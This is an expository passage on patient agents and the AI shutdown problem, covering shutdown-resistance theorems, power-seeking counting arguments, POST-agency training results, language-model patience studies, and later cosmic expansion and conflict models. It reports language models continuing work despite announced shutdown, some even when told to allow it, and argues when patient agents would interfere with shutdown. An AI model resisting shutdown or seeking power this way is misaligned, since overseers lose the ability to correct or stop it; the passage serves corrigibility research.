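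In these examples the agent learns nothing from people wanting to shut it down. Thorstad objects that a shutdown request is evidence: an agent that cares about human welfare should conclude from an urgent request that carrying on may do great harm, and it may then prefer to stop. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes also has a separate reason not to interfere after such a request, which violates the last of the six conditions. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

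Thornley considered training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. He doubts that developers could tell whether this aversion covered every kind of interference, or whether it was strong enough to hold when interfering would bring an unusually large gain. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find an exception. Thorstad replies that developers need this special aversion only if the agent otherwise cares so little about people that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. The theorems show that patience alone won't keep an agent from interfering, and that under their conditions it increases how much the agent will give up to interfere, but they don't show that agents will care so little about people.

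### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), examines how many goals favour staying on. In their models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its goal is a set of rewards, one for each state, including being off. They assign a list of rewards to the states in every possible way and count how many of these assignments make it best to go one way rather than another.

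Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or enter a hallway. From the hallway it moves to one of three rooms in the next period and stays there forever. The off state, the hallway and the rooms receive the rewards 1 to 5 in some order, which makes 120 possible goals. An agent that looks only at the next period compares the off state with the hallway, so it switches itself off for half of the goals. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 switches itself off only if the off state has a higher reward than all three rooms, which holds for a quarter of the goals. With ten rooms instead of three, the share would fall to one in eleven for a sufficiently patient agent.

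The count relies on a symmetry. If a goal favours the off state, swapping that state's reward with the reward of any of the three rooms produces a goal that favours that room. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that oppose it. For the argument to hold in general, there must be a way to relabel the states so that everything the agent can reach by shutting down matches something it can reach by staying on. The discount factor has to be near 1 because the swap concerns the states in which the agent ends up. An impatient agent also gives weight to rewards along the way, such as in the hallway, and these can reverse its choice.

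Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the idea to an agent in a situation outside its training. They swap the rewards of the off state and a state the agent can keep returning to. If the original goal favoured shutdown, the new one does not, provided the discount factor is high enough. Suppose that after the swap the off state gives a reward of 1 per period, and the other state gives 5 per period but only after twenty periods without reward. Staying on is then better if $5\,\delta^{20} > 1$, which holds for discount factors above about 0.92.

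Predicting behaviour from such counts requires an assumption about which goals agents actually have. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that leads to the best behaviour during it. Thorstad finds this implausible, because it implies that an agent learns nothing in training about states it hasn't visited. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never met one. Similarly, an agent that receives a shutdown request in a new situation may have learned to honour such requests in similar situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also by Thorstad, objects to Turner's argument on the grounds that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its values is a poor guide to its behaviour under the values it has.

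In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption of random goals but still finds less convergence than Bostrom claimed. In his models, a rational agent with randomly chosen desires leans towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. He finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. In his formal analysis, *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepts that power is useful for many goals, but shows that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the convergence thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

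The counting theorems explain the effect of patience better than they predict whether an agent will resist being switched off. Someone who knows the agent's goal does not need the count to make that prediction. In the example with three rooms, an agent whose goal is to be off will switch itself off at any discount factor.

### Agents without a preference about their own length

Thornley's own solution is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of periods before shutdown. Such an agent prefers a long trajectory with 5 discoveries to an equally long one with 4, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

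Preference here means reliable choice, so an agent without a preference between two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. This differs from exact indifference because the agent doesn't come to choose one option reliably, however much that option improves. The agent picks at random between 1 discovery in a short life and 1,000 in a long one, and still does so if the short life offers 500. Thornley compares this with someone who wavers between pistachio and mint ice cream and still wavers when the mint comes with chocolate chips, although she prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

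Such gaps can lead an agent through a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free. An agent might fill its gaps to avoid this, but Thornley argues that it can protect itself just as well by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but a developer only needs it to be possible.

Most actions don't fix the time of shutdown but only change its probability. For these cases Thornley defined timestep dominance in an earlier forum post, also titled *The Shutdown Problem*. An option timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected utility for every time at which shutdown might come, and more for at least one of them. His example has two possible times of shutdown:

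| | Chance of early shutdown | Total utility if shutdown is early | Total utility if it is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total resists shutdown, because resisting makes a longer life more likely. But for any given shutdown time, the agent's total is 1 higher if it leaves the button alone. Resisting is dominated in this sense, so an agent that rejects dominated options leaves the button alone, however patient it is.

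Thornley argues that this result is general because resistance always takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. The argument holds only if diverting these resources lowers the agent's utility for at least one time of shutdown, without raising it for any other. If resisting took no resources, or helped with the agent's work, dominance would not rule it out.

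In the 2025 paper, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, from POST and further conditions. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown in any period.

Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can take 1 unit of utility now and nothing later, or nothing now and 10 units in every later period until shutdown. Taking the 1 unit is better if shutdown comes right after the first period, and investing is better if it comes later. Neither option dominates, so the agent can follow another rule that favours investment. It can also avoid collisions in traffic. If the button press will come in period 6 whatever the agent does, a collision makes its remaining periods worthless but doesn't change the length of its life in Thornley's sense. Waiting for the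 road to clear gives it 4 units of utility, while crossing at once gives it an average of 3.

The drawback is that such an agent can be somewhat reckless. Suppose an agent wants only money and can earn 1 by working or 2 by stealing, after which it earns 1 per period until shutdown. Stealing makes an early shutdown much more likely, but it dominates working because it brings in more money for every possible time of shutdown. Thornley thinks this recklessness is unavoidable, because an agent that worked honestly just to avoid shutdown would also spend money to avoid shutdown in a case with the same payoffs. However, people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

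### Can training produce such agents?

To train for POST, developers let an agent face the same situation many times without any memory of its earlier choices, and reduce its reward for picking the same length again. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced this reward for simple agents that collect coins on a grid. For a coin of value $c$ in round $r$, the reward is

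$$\lambda^{\,n-(r-1)/q}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $q$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of this length. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long life in both of the first two rounds gets 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times the normal reward for the short life. Since it can't remember what it chose, it does best to choose at random.

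In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this on neural networks and two language models. They measured neutrality, which is 1 if an agent chooses each of two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects given the length it chose. On grids they had not seen in training, the neural networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. Their usefulness was 11% or 18% higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm.

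The language models chose between written options. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the longer life a probability of 99.5% and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose the worse of two lives of the same length.

In a harder test, the agents could delay shutdown. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each given length, so a neutral agent should refuse.

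| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying for delay | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts on which delay was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Cullen and colleagues had not trained the models on choices of this kind, so some of the training's effect had generalised. But a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still accept a loss to delay shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases. In a control test, Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when delay improved its score for every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid delaying shutdown in general.

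Thorstad's main criticism is that the measure of usefulness leaves out the coins an agent misses because its life was short. In one of the grids, an agent can collect 2 in a short life or 4 in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long life collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3, yet both count as fully useful. If the long life offered 400, the neutral agent would average 201, and Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit. With two possible life lengths, the loss is always less than half of what the agent could have collected, but that share can grow as the number of lengths increases.

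Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that counting the coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but they reject that measure because an agent can score well on it only by preferring to run longer. The loss is also greatest when the agent can choose exactly how long it runs. If every option leaves some chance of every length, as Thornley expects in practice, the agent no longer has to choose at random and loses only what it could have gained by making sacrifices to run longer.

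POST also does not settle whether an agent will create other agents. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors granted that an agent with POST might do so if that served its goals for each trajectory length. Exact copies would share its neutrality, but POST does not guarantee that every new agent will.

### Making agents short-sighted instead

A developer could also lower the discount factor. The table below uses the earlier example of a 50% chance of shutdown in period 10 and adds an investment that pays off after 50 periods. The last column shows the smallest payoff per unit invested that the agent will accept.

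| Discount factor | Value of preventing the shutdown | Payoff needed after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.27 | about 70,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 194 |
| 0.944 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 495 | 1.05 |

If the agent must always give up at least 5 to interfere with the button, a discount factor just below 0.944 keeps it from doing so in this example. The same discount factor also makes the agent reject any fifty-period project that returns less than about eighteen times what it puts in. Thornley considers short-sighted agents promising but points out that any increase in patience makes them both more useful and willing to give up more to interfere. Preventing interference therefore depends on whether people can keep the required sacrifice larger than the agent would accept.

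An agent that discounts the future also has less reason to prevent a shutdown that is further away. At a discount factor of 0.9, preventing a shutdown ten periods away is worth 1.7 to the agent, and preventing one due in the next period is worth 4.5. Short-sightedness therefore protects better against preparations made long in advance than against resistance at the last moment.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) discusses giving agents short-term goals. Such an agent has less time to benefit from power, but people will want help with tasks that take a long time, such as running a company. They could divide such a task into short pieces and do the long-range planning themselves, though this would save much less labour than they hoped. An agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense avoids this particular loss because it can still give full weight to distant results.

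### How patient are language models?

These theorems apply to agents with stable preferences over time, and researchers have begun to test whether language models have any. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between sums of money at different dates in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve well and constant discounting poorly. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward after a delay $D$ the weight

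$$\frac{1}{1+kD}$$

which falls steeply at first and more slowly later, and leads to reversals like those of the farmer with the early feast. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire designed for people, with delays in days. They report a discount rate $k$ below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward 100 days away keeps at least 67% of its value for a model and about 43% for a person. But reasoning in writing before answering made a small Qwen model less patient and a larger one more patient, so measured patience depends on how the model arrives at its answer.

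Some of these models may not discount consistently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, varying the delay and the premium for waiting. For most models, the fitted probability of waiting did not rise with the premium and fall with the delay, as any normal form of discounting requires. This does not contradict the result for GPT-4o, because the studies used different models and questions, but it shows that a good fit for one model can't be assumed for others.

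Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a stated time horizon into account. They offered \$20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a horizon of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared. When no horizon was stated, its preference had been stable regardless of order. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose the sum that would arrive in time in 95–100% of cases, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

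The small Qwen model represents time horizons internally. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a suitable vector to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds that it favoured a long-term answer over a short-term one by up to 3.4. A stronger intervention made its writing worse. Developers may therefore be able to adjust a model's apparent patience, but this experiment did not test what the model would do over a long task.

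Experiments on shutdown do not isolate patience either. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and announced a shutdown partway through. The three most capable models kept working in 88–95% of trials. When they were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) found that clearer instructions on how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. The models had been given a task to finish, so a conflict between instructions may explain their persistence without any concern for the distant future.

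Cullen and colleagues' two language models allow a more direct comparison between stated choices and choices that required payment. Before the special training, Qwen almost always preferred the longer life when the options were certain, but it paid to make a longer life more likely only 62% of the time, even though paying always raised its expected score. Its stated preference was therefore a poor guide to how often it would pay. Llama preferred the longer life less often than Qwen and also paid less often, but with only two models, this pattern may be a coincidence.

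## When does a long-run agent expand, and when does it wait?

An agent can give up present benefits to gain resources as well as to survive. Expansion is worthwhile if the new resources add more to what the agent can later achieve than it gives up to get them. Suppose a settlement can found further sites by giving up 0.05 units of utility for each. A site that still stands in a hundred years is worth 1, and each site has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed before then. The table shows expected utility at that date for three kinds of values.

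| Number of sites | Every surviving site counts | One surviving site is enough | Only the original site counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 | almost 1 | 0.9 |

If the agent does not discount and its utility is linear in resources, as in the second column, it founds as many sites as it can. If one site is enough, it founds a second as a reserve and then stops, because a third would add only 0.009. If it cares only about the original site, it founds no others unless they can supply or protect that site.

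Patience also affects whether an agent expands, but less than the shape of its utility function does. With linear utility, a new site is worthwhile at any yearly discount factor above about 0.972. With bounded utility, even the second site requires a factor above 0.994, and a third is not worthwhile at any discount factor. The last two columns suggest that some long-run values lead to very little expansion, whereas the researcher Paul Christiano has claimed that all of them lead to expansion.

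Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate how much matter a civilisation could reach if it started from one galactic supercluster. Spreading at half the speed of light would give it about 1,900 times the supercluster's mass, and spreading at 99% of that speed about 69,000 times. The estimates use matter densities from astronomy and assume that future technology could reach these speeds.

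The universe is expanding ever faster, so separate clusters of galaxies will lose contact with each other within roughly 100 billion years. This makes no difference to an agent that values happiness or beauty wherever it occurs. An agent that values only what its whole civilisation can share gains little from distant colonies, although it could try to bring matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that ideal engines could collect about 2,700 times the supercluster's own mass, but would use up 92% of all the matter within reach. If the engines couldn't use diffuse gas and dark matter, they would collect about a hundredth as much.

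### Speed against safety

If expansion is so valuable, delaying it seems to lose a great deal of value. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss for our supercluster, which has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than $10^{13}$ potential lives. If civilisations ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about $10^{29}$. The star count is a rough astronomical estimate, and the computers exist only as designs.

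Bostrom nevertheless concluded that an agent that adds up all these lives should care far more about safety than about speed. Suppose the resources last $T$ years, expansion succeeds with probability $P$, and it starts after a delay of $d$ years. The expected total is proportional to

$$P\,(T-d)$$

If $T$ is a billion years, a one-year delay reduces the total by a billionth. Raising $P$ from 0.99 to 1 is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. If $P$ starts lower, the same one-point increase is worth a longer delay.

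By contrast, an agent that discounts accepts a delay of $d$ years for this one-point gain only if $\delta^d \ge 0.99$, where $\delta$ is its yearly discount factor.

| Yearly discount factor | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 4 months |
| 0.99 | 1 year |
| 0.999 | 10 years |
| 0.999999 | 10,000 years |
| 1 | 10 million years |

Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, and the table shows roughly how much. People can realistically change the date of expansion by years or decades. At an annual discount factor of 0.999, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one percentage point. At 0.97, the same delay would have to raise the chance of success from 74% to 100%.

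The loss from delay may be even smaller than a billionth per year, because Bostrom's figure assumes that resources go to waste steadily until an agent arrives to use them. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its life, so an agent that could convert matter directly into energy would lose little by arriving late, apart from what the expansion of the universe had carried out of reach. Bounded utility also favours safety. If a small part of the reachable matter is enough for the agent, it can wait a long time and lose almost nothing, but it would still lose everything if it failed.

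### When the values belong to people now alive

The argument for safety weakens if the agent cares only about a particular group whose members are dying. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned for existing people would give more weight to speed, since those people can benefit only if they live long enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyses this trade-off for artificial intelligence that could cure ageing or kill everyone.

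His simplest model gives people 40 more years on average without such a system and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance $x$ of universal death satisfies

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

that is, if $x$ is below about 97%. But this compares an immediate launch only with never launching at all. If safety research lowers the risk, waiting for a while is often better than either.

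Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, and let the risk $P$ of a fatal launch fall at a rate $r$ per year. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by $rP$, and it also adds a year of present life, which is worth $m_1$ of the long life to come. Against this, people may die during that year and miss the long life, which costs $m_0(1-P)$. The best moment comes when the gain and the cost are equal:

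$$rP+m_1=m_0(1-P)\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

With Bostrom's life expectancies and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 19%, which takes nine and a half years if it starts at 50%. If research lowered the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because waiting would gain little. At a rate of 100% a year, they should wait about three years, by which time most of the danger has gone. Bostrom likewise finds the longest delays at intermediate rates of progress.

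Impatience can push the date either way. The table gives the best delay for the same example.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as good as now | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |

An impatient agent is less willing to risk its present life for a launch that only makes life longer, because most of that benefit is far away. But if the launch also makes life much better, the improvement begins immediately, and an impatient agent doesn't want to wait for it. Bostrom finds the same reversal in his own model.

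An agent that cares about humanity's whole future can use the same formula with different hazards. Here $m_0$ is the yearly risk that humanity ends for other reasons, say 0.1%, and $m_1$ is close to zero. This agent launches only when the risk from launching has fallen to 1%, after 39 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that humanity can rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher ones.

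In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once developers have the finished system to study. The best policy is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Old or sick people have reason to prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people do. The death rates in these models come from population statistics, but nobody has measured the risk of a launch or how fast research reduces it.

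### Does slower growth make a civilisation safer?

A delay helps a long-run agent only if it reduces the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology as a whole often has the opposite effect. In their basic model the hazard rate $h$ depends on the level of technology $A$. If technology advances at a speed $\dot A$, a civilisation spends $1/\dot A$ years on each unit of progress, so its cumulative risk from the starting level $A_0$ onwards is

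$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and it survives forever with probability $e^{-X}$, leaving natural disasters aside.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year during a century of dangerous technology and is safe afterwards. Its chance of survival is 90.5%. If it gets through the same technologies in fifty years, that chance rises to 95.1%. If it stops halfway, it faces the risk forever and eventually perishes. If the risk never falls towards zero at any level of technology, catastrophe is certain however fast the world grows, although faster growth may bring it sooner.

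Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope that later technology will be safer. In a second model, new technology always raises the hazard, but a planner can give up some consumption to lower it. A poor society gives up none, because it needs the consumption and has a less valuable future to protect. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and its future is worth more, so it gives up more of it for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

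The hazard falls fast enough to give the civilisation a chance of lasting forever only if utility has a ceiling, which requires a curvature above 1 in the measure used earlier for savers. The planner weighs the gain from consuming slightly more against the added risk to the future. With a ceiling, that gain shrinks towards zero while the value of the future approaches a fixed amount, so the planner accepts less and less risk. With a curvature below 1, the gain and the value of the future keep growing at the same rate, so the planner keeps accepting a constant hazard, which eventually destroys the civilisation.

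This dividing line is the same at every discount rate for which a best plan exists, but a more patient planner buys more safety. A proportional cut in the discount rate has roughly the same effect as a permanent proportional rise in wealth. With a discount rate and growth rate of 2% each, a curvature of 1.5 and a current hazard of 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving from today. Jumping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. They took the economic parameters from earlier research but chose the shape of the hazard partly to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% figure is illustrative.

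This result assumes that growth speeds up dangerous and protective technologies together. If safety improves on its own schedule, accelerating everything else can turn a finite cumulative risk into an infinite one. The result also changes if the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than living with it. If each new invention carries a fixed 0.1% risk however fast it arrives, speed makes no difference and stopping is safest. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, long-run agents have reason to speed up growth, as do agents that want more consumption now.

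### Taking resources now and using them later

An agent can also expand early and leave what it gains unused. Sandberg and colleagues propose that old alien civilisations may have done this, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals during hot summers.

Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, a result in the physics of computation. Erasing one bit of information into surroundings at temperature $T$ takes at least

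$$E = kT\ln 2$$

units of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Even a nearly perfect computer must erase bits to correct its errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and as the universe expands, it will cool to about $3\times10^{-30}$ degrees over the next 1.4 trillion years. The same stored energy would then pay for about $10^{30}$ times as many erasures. On this calculation, the mass of the Earth, used late enough, could power more computation than the entire observable universe could today.

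The number of computations that a unit of energy can power thus grows by about 5% per billion years. This resembles the feast that improved by 5% per period, except that the universe eventually stops cooling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the end of cooling avoids Koopmans's paradox, in which an agent postpones consumption forever.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate and hazard rate together stay below about 5% per billion years. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could hibernate through the wait, so that it discounts only the time it experiences. Hibernation would not lower the risk of destruction, however, and a yearly hazard of one in a billion would be about twenty times that limit. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilisations to have reduced such risks to a minimum. A civilisation with bounded wants could stay at home and wait, but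 it would risk losing its territory to more expansive neighbours.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claimed gain from waiting. Erasing a bit moves entropy (disorder) out of the computer and into something else. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to move it into the background radiation, but the present universe is full of other matter that can still absorb entropy. For instance, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can erase bits until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the bodies were from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of empty space. An agent therefore loses nothing by using such matter now instead of waiting.

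Waiting starts to pay only when the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. Suppose this matter has a heat capacity $C$ and a temperature $T_R$. By using the difference between it and the colder background, the agent can erase at most

$$N=\frac{C}{k\ln2}\left(\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}\right)$$

bits. At $T_R=300$ degrees, the bracket is about 94 if the background is at 3 degrees and about 100,000 if it is at 0.003. An impatient agent that starts at 3 degrees cools its matter to that temperature and gains almost nothing from the later cooling, because it uses up each new difference while it is still tiny.

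Bennett and colleagues find that, before that stage, the cooling of space gives an agent another reason to expand, because it can use even inert matter to enclose some of the background radiation, creating another store to exploit. On their account, a long-run agent should first take control of everything within reach, and it can start using much of it right away.

The background temperature has been measured, and Landauer's principle follows from well-established thermodynamics. The final temperature is extrapolated from the universe's present expansion. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model simplifies the radiation, and that a more realistic treatment might overturn both sides' conclusions about the far future. Their objection about the present depends less on how the radiation is modeled, because today's universe is clearly far from equilibrium.

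### When others want the same resources

An agent alone in the universe can choose how fast to spread, but competitors may limit that choice. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at a star, build up resources there and send out "seeds" to settle more stars. In the model, whoever arrives first keeps the star, nobody can enforce claims in advance, and colonies differ in what they want.

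Suppose a colony can build eight seeds, and half of those still travelling fail in every ten light years. If it aims at stars ten light years away, four seeds arrive on average and its line multiplies. If it aims thirty light years away, only one arrives. But that line takes fewer pauses to build new seeds and so moves ahead faster, and after enough generations only lines like it remain at the front. In Hanson's notation, $x$ is the distance between successive colonies, $T$ the time between them, and $G$ the average number of new colonies that each one founds. Colonists at the front must solve

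$$\max \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\ge 1$$

Colonists at the front put all their growth into speed and keep only enough to replace themselves. Those who stop to enjoy their resources, or save them until the universe is colder, fall behind the front, whatever their discount factor.

Colonists may spread fastest if they wait before launching, because a colony that is still growing quickly can send many more seeds later. In two versions of the model, Hanson shows that colonists should not launch until growth at home has slowed. He infers that colonists with the preferences that competition selects for would not leave our solar system while economic growth was still accelerating.

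These results depend on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behaviour at such a frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate. In a 1998 message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson noted that effective property rights could only slow the wave, since without them it already moves as fast as possible.

The selection effect also needs many generations of colonies. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) contrasts Hanson's short hops with the direct launches in an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, where a civilisation uses a small fraction of one solar system to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. With so few generations, colonists who spend everything on speed have less time to outcompete the rest.

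Sandberg's formulas give a rough idea of how much matter expansion would use. A probe that travels at 80% of light speed and brakes with an ideal engine must weigh at least three times as much as its payload at launch. For a payload of 30 grams, one of the sizes he mentions, the probe weighs 90 grams, and launching it takes the energy equivalent of another 60 grams of matter. Ten billion such probes would use up 1.5 million tonnes. With fusion rockets for braking, they would need about 5 billion tonnes, still a tiny fraction of the Moon's mass. These figures follow from known physics, but they assume perfect conversion of matter into launch energy and machines that can rebuild themselves from raw material after millions of years in space, neither of which anyone has achieved.

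Over such distances, patience can win a race. A ship that leaves $d$ years later but travels at $v_2$ instead of $v_1$ still arrives first over a distance $L$ if

$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right)>d$$

A probe travelling a billion light years arrives about 39 million years sooner at 51% of the speed of light than at 50%. A group that expects its technology to improve therefore has reason to delay its launch. It can also settle nearby systems slowly at first and use their resources to send faster probes to distant ones.

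Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize what another group has settled, so the analysis leaves out spending on arms. Under this assumption, if two groups wait until their technology stops improving and can observe each other's preparations, the one with more resources can reach every destination first. The weaker group's best chance may be to launch early and in secret.

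## Does caring about the future make rivals cooperate or fight?

Many rivals can seize what the others hold, unlike the groups in Sandberg's race for distant galaxies. Game theorists usually think such rivals cooperate more readily if they care about the future, but some economists have described conditions under which patience leads them to war.

### How the future can enforce cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose a player's payoffs in each round are:

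| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, both defect and get 1. If they play forever, each can follow a rule called the grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and to defect in every round after that. A player who faces this rule can get 3 in every round, or 5 once and then 1 forever. Cooperating is at least as good if

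$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

that is, if the discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Defecting brings an extra 2 now and costs 2 in every later round. Game theorists call the weight of later rounds in a player's present choice the shadow of the future.

The threat works less well if players are slow to notice a defection. If a player can defect for $k$ rounds before the other responds, the condition becomes $\delta^k\ge 0.5$. With a delay of ten rounds, the players need a discount factor of at least 0.93.

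The folk theorem extends this result to other games and payoffs. It got its name because game theorists knew early versions before anyone published them. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. It covers any average payoffs that the players can jointly reach and that give each player more than the worst the others can force on it. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces these payoffs. In this equilibrium, no player gains by departing alone from its strategy, even when the strategy requires it to carry out a punishment. The players must face the same game in every round, observe each other's past moves and have no known last round. With three or more players, their payoffs must also vary independently enough that the others can punish one player without punishing themselves.

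Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the lowest payoff one player can force on the other is 1. Patient players can therefore sustain 3 each, or a lopsided arrangement in which one defects in almost two thirds of the rounds and averages 4.3, while the other gets barely more than 1. Both players defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

### When patient rivals go to war

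The folk theorem does not apply if one player can remove the other from the game. In *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, McBride and Skaperdas (2005) model two groups that compete for output each period. The groups can agree on how to divide the current output, but they cannot make a binding contract to limit arms, so each has to keep arming to protect its share. War destroys part of one period's output, but the loser can never challenge the winner again, so the winner keeps all later output without needing arms.

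As an illustration, let the output be 100 per period and let each side spend 20 on arms. If they split the output equally, armed peace gives each of them 30. War destroys 40, and each side has an even chance of winning. A side that fights has already paid 20 for its arms and has a 50% chance of getting the remaining 60, so it expects 10 in the first period. In every later period it expects half of 100. The two values are

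$$\underbrace{\frac{30}{1-\delta}}_{\text{armed peace}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{10+\frac{50\,\delta}{1-\delta}}_{\text{war}}$$

and war is better if $\delta$ exceeds 0.5. On average, it costs each side 20 now and saves each side 20 in every later period. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings an immediate gain and a later cost, whereas in this model war brings an immediate cost and a later gain.

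| Discount factor | Armed peace | War | Disarmed peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 43 | 31 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 460 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 4,960 | 5,000 |

An agent that judges outcomes by their long-run average ignores the destruction, because it lasts for only one period. It compares 30 with an expected 50.

The last column of the table shows that both sides would do best to disarm. But if one disarms, the other can arm, attack and be sure of winning. The attacker gets 40 in the first period and 100 in every later one, instead of 50 in every period, which is worth more to it at any discount factor above 1/6. A grim trigger can't prevent the attack because the victim would no longer be there to retaliate.

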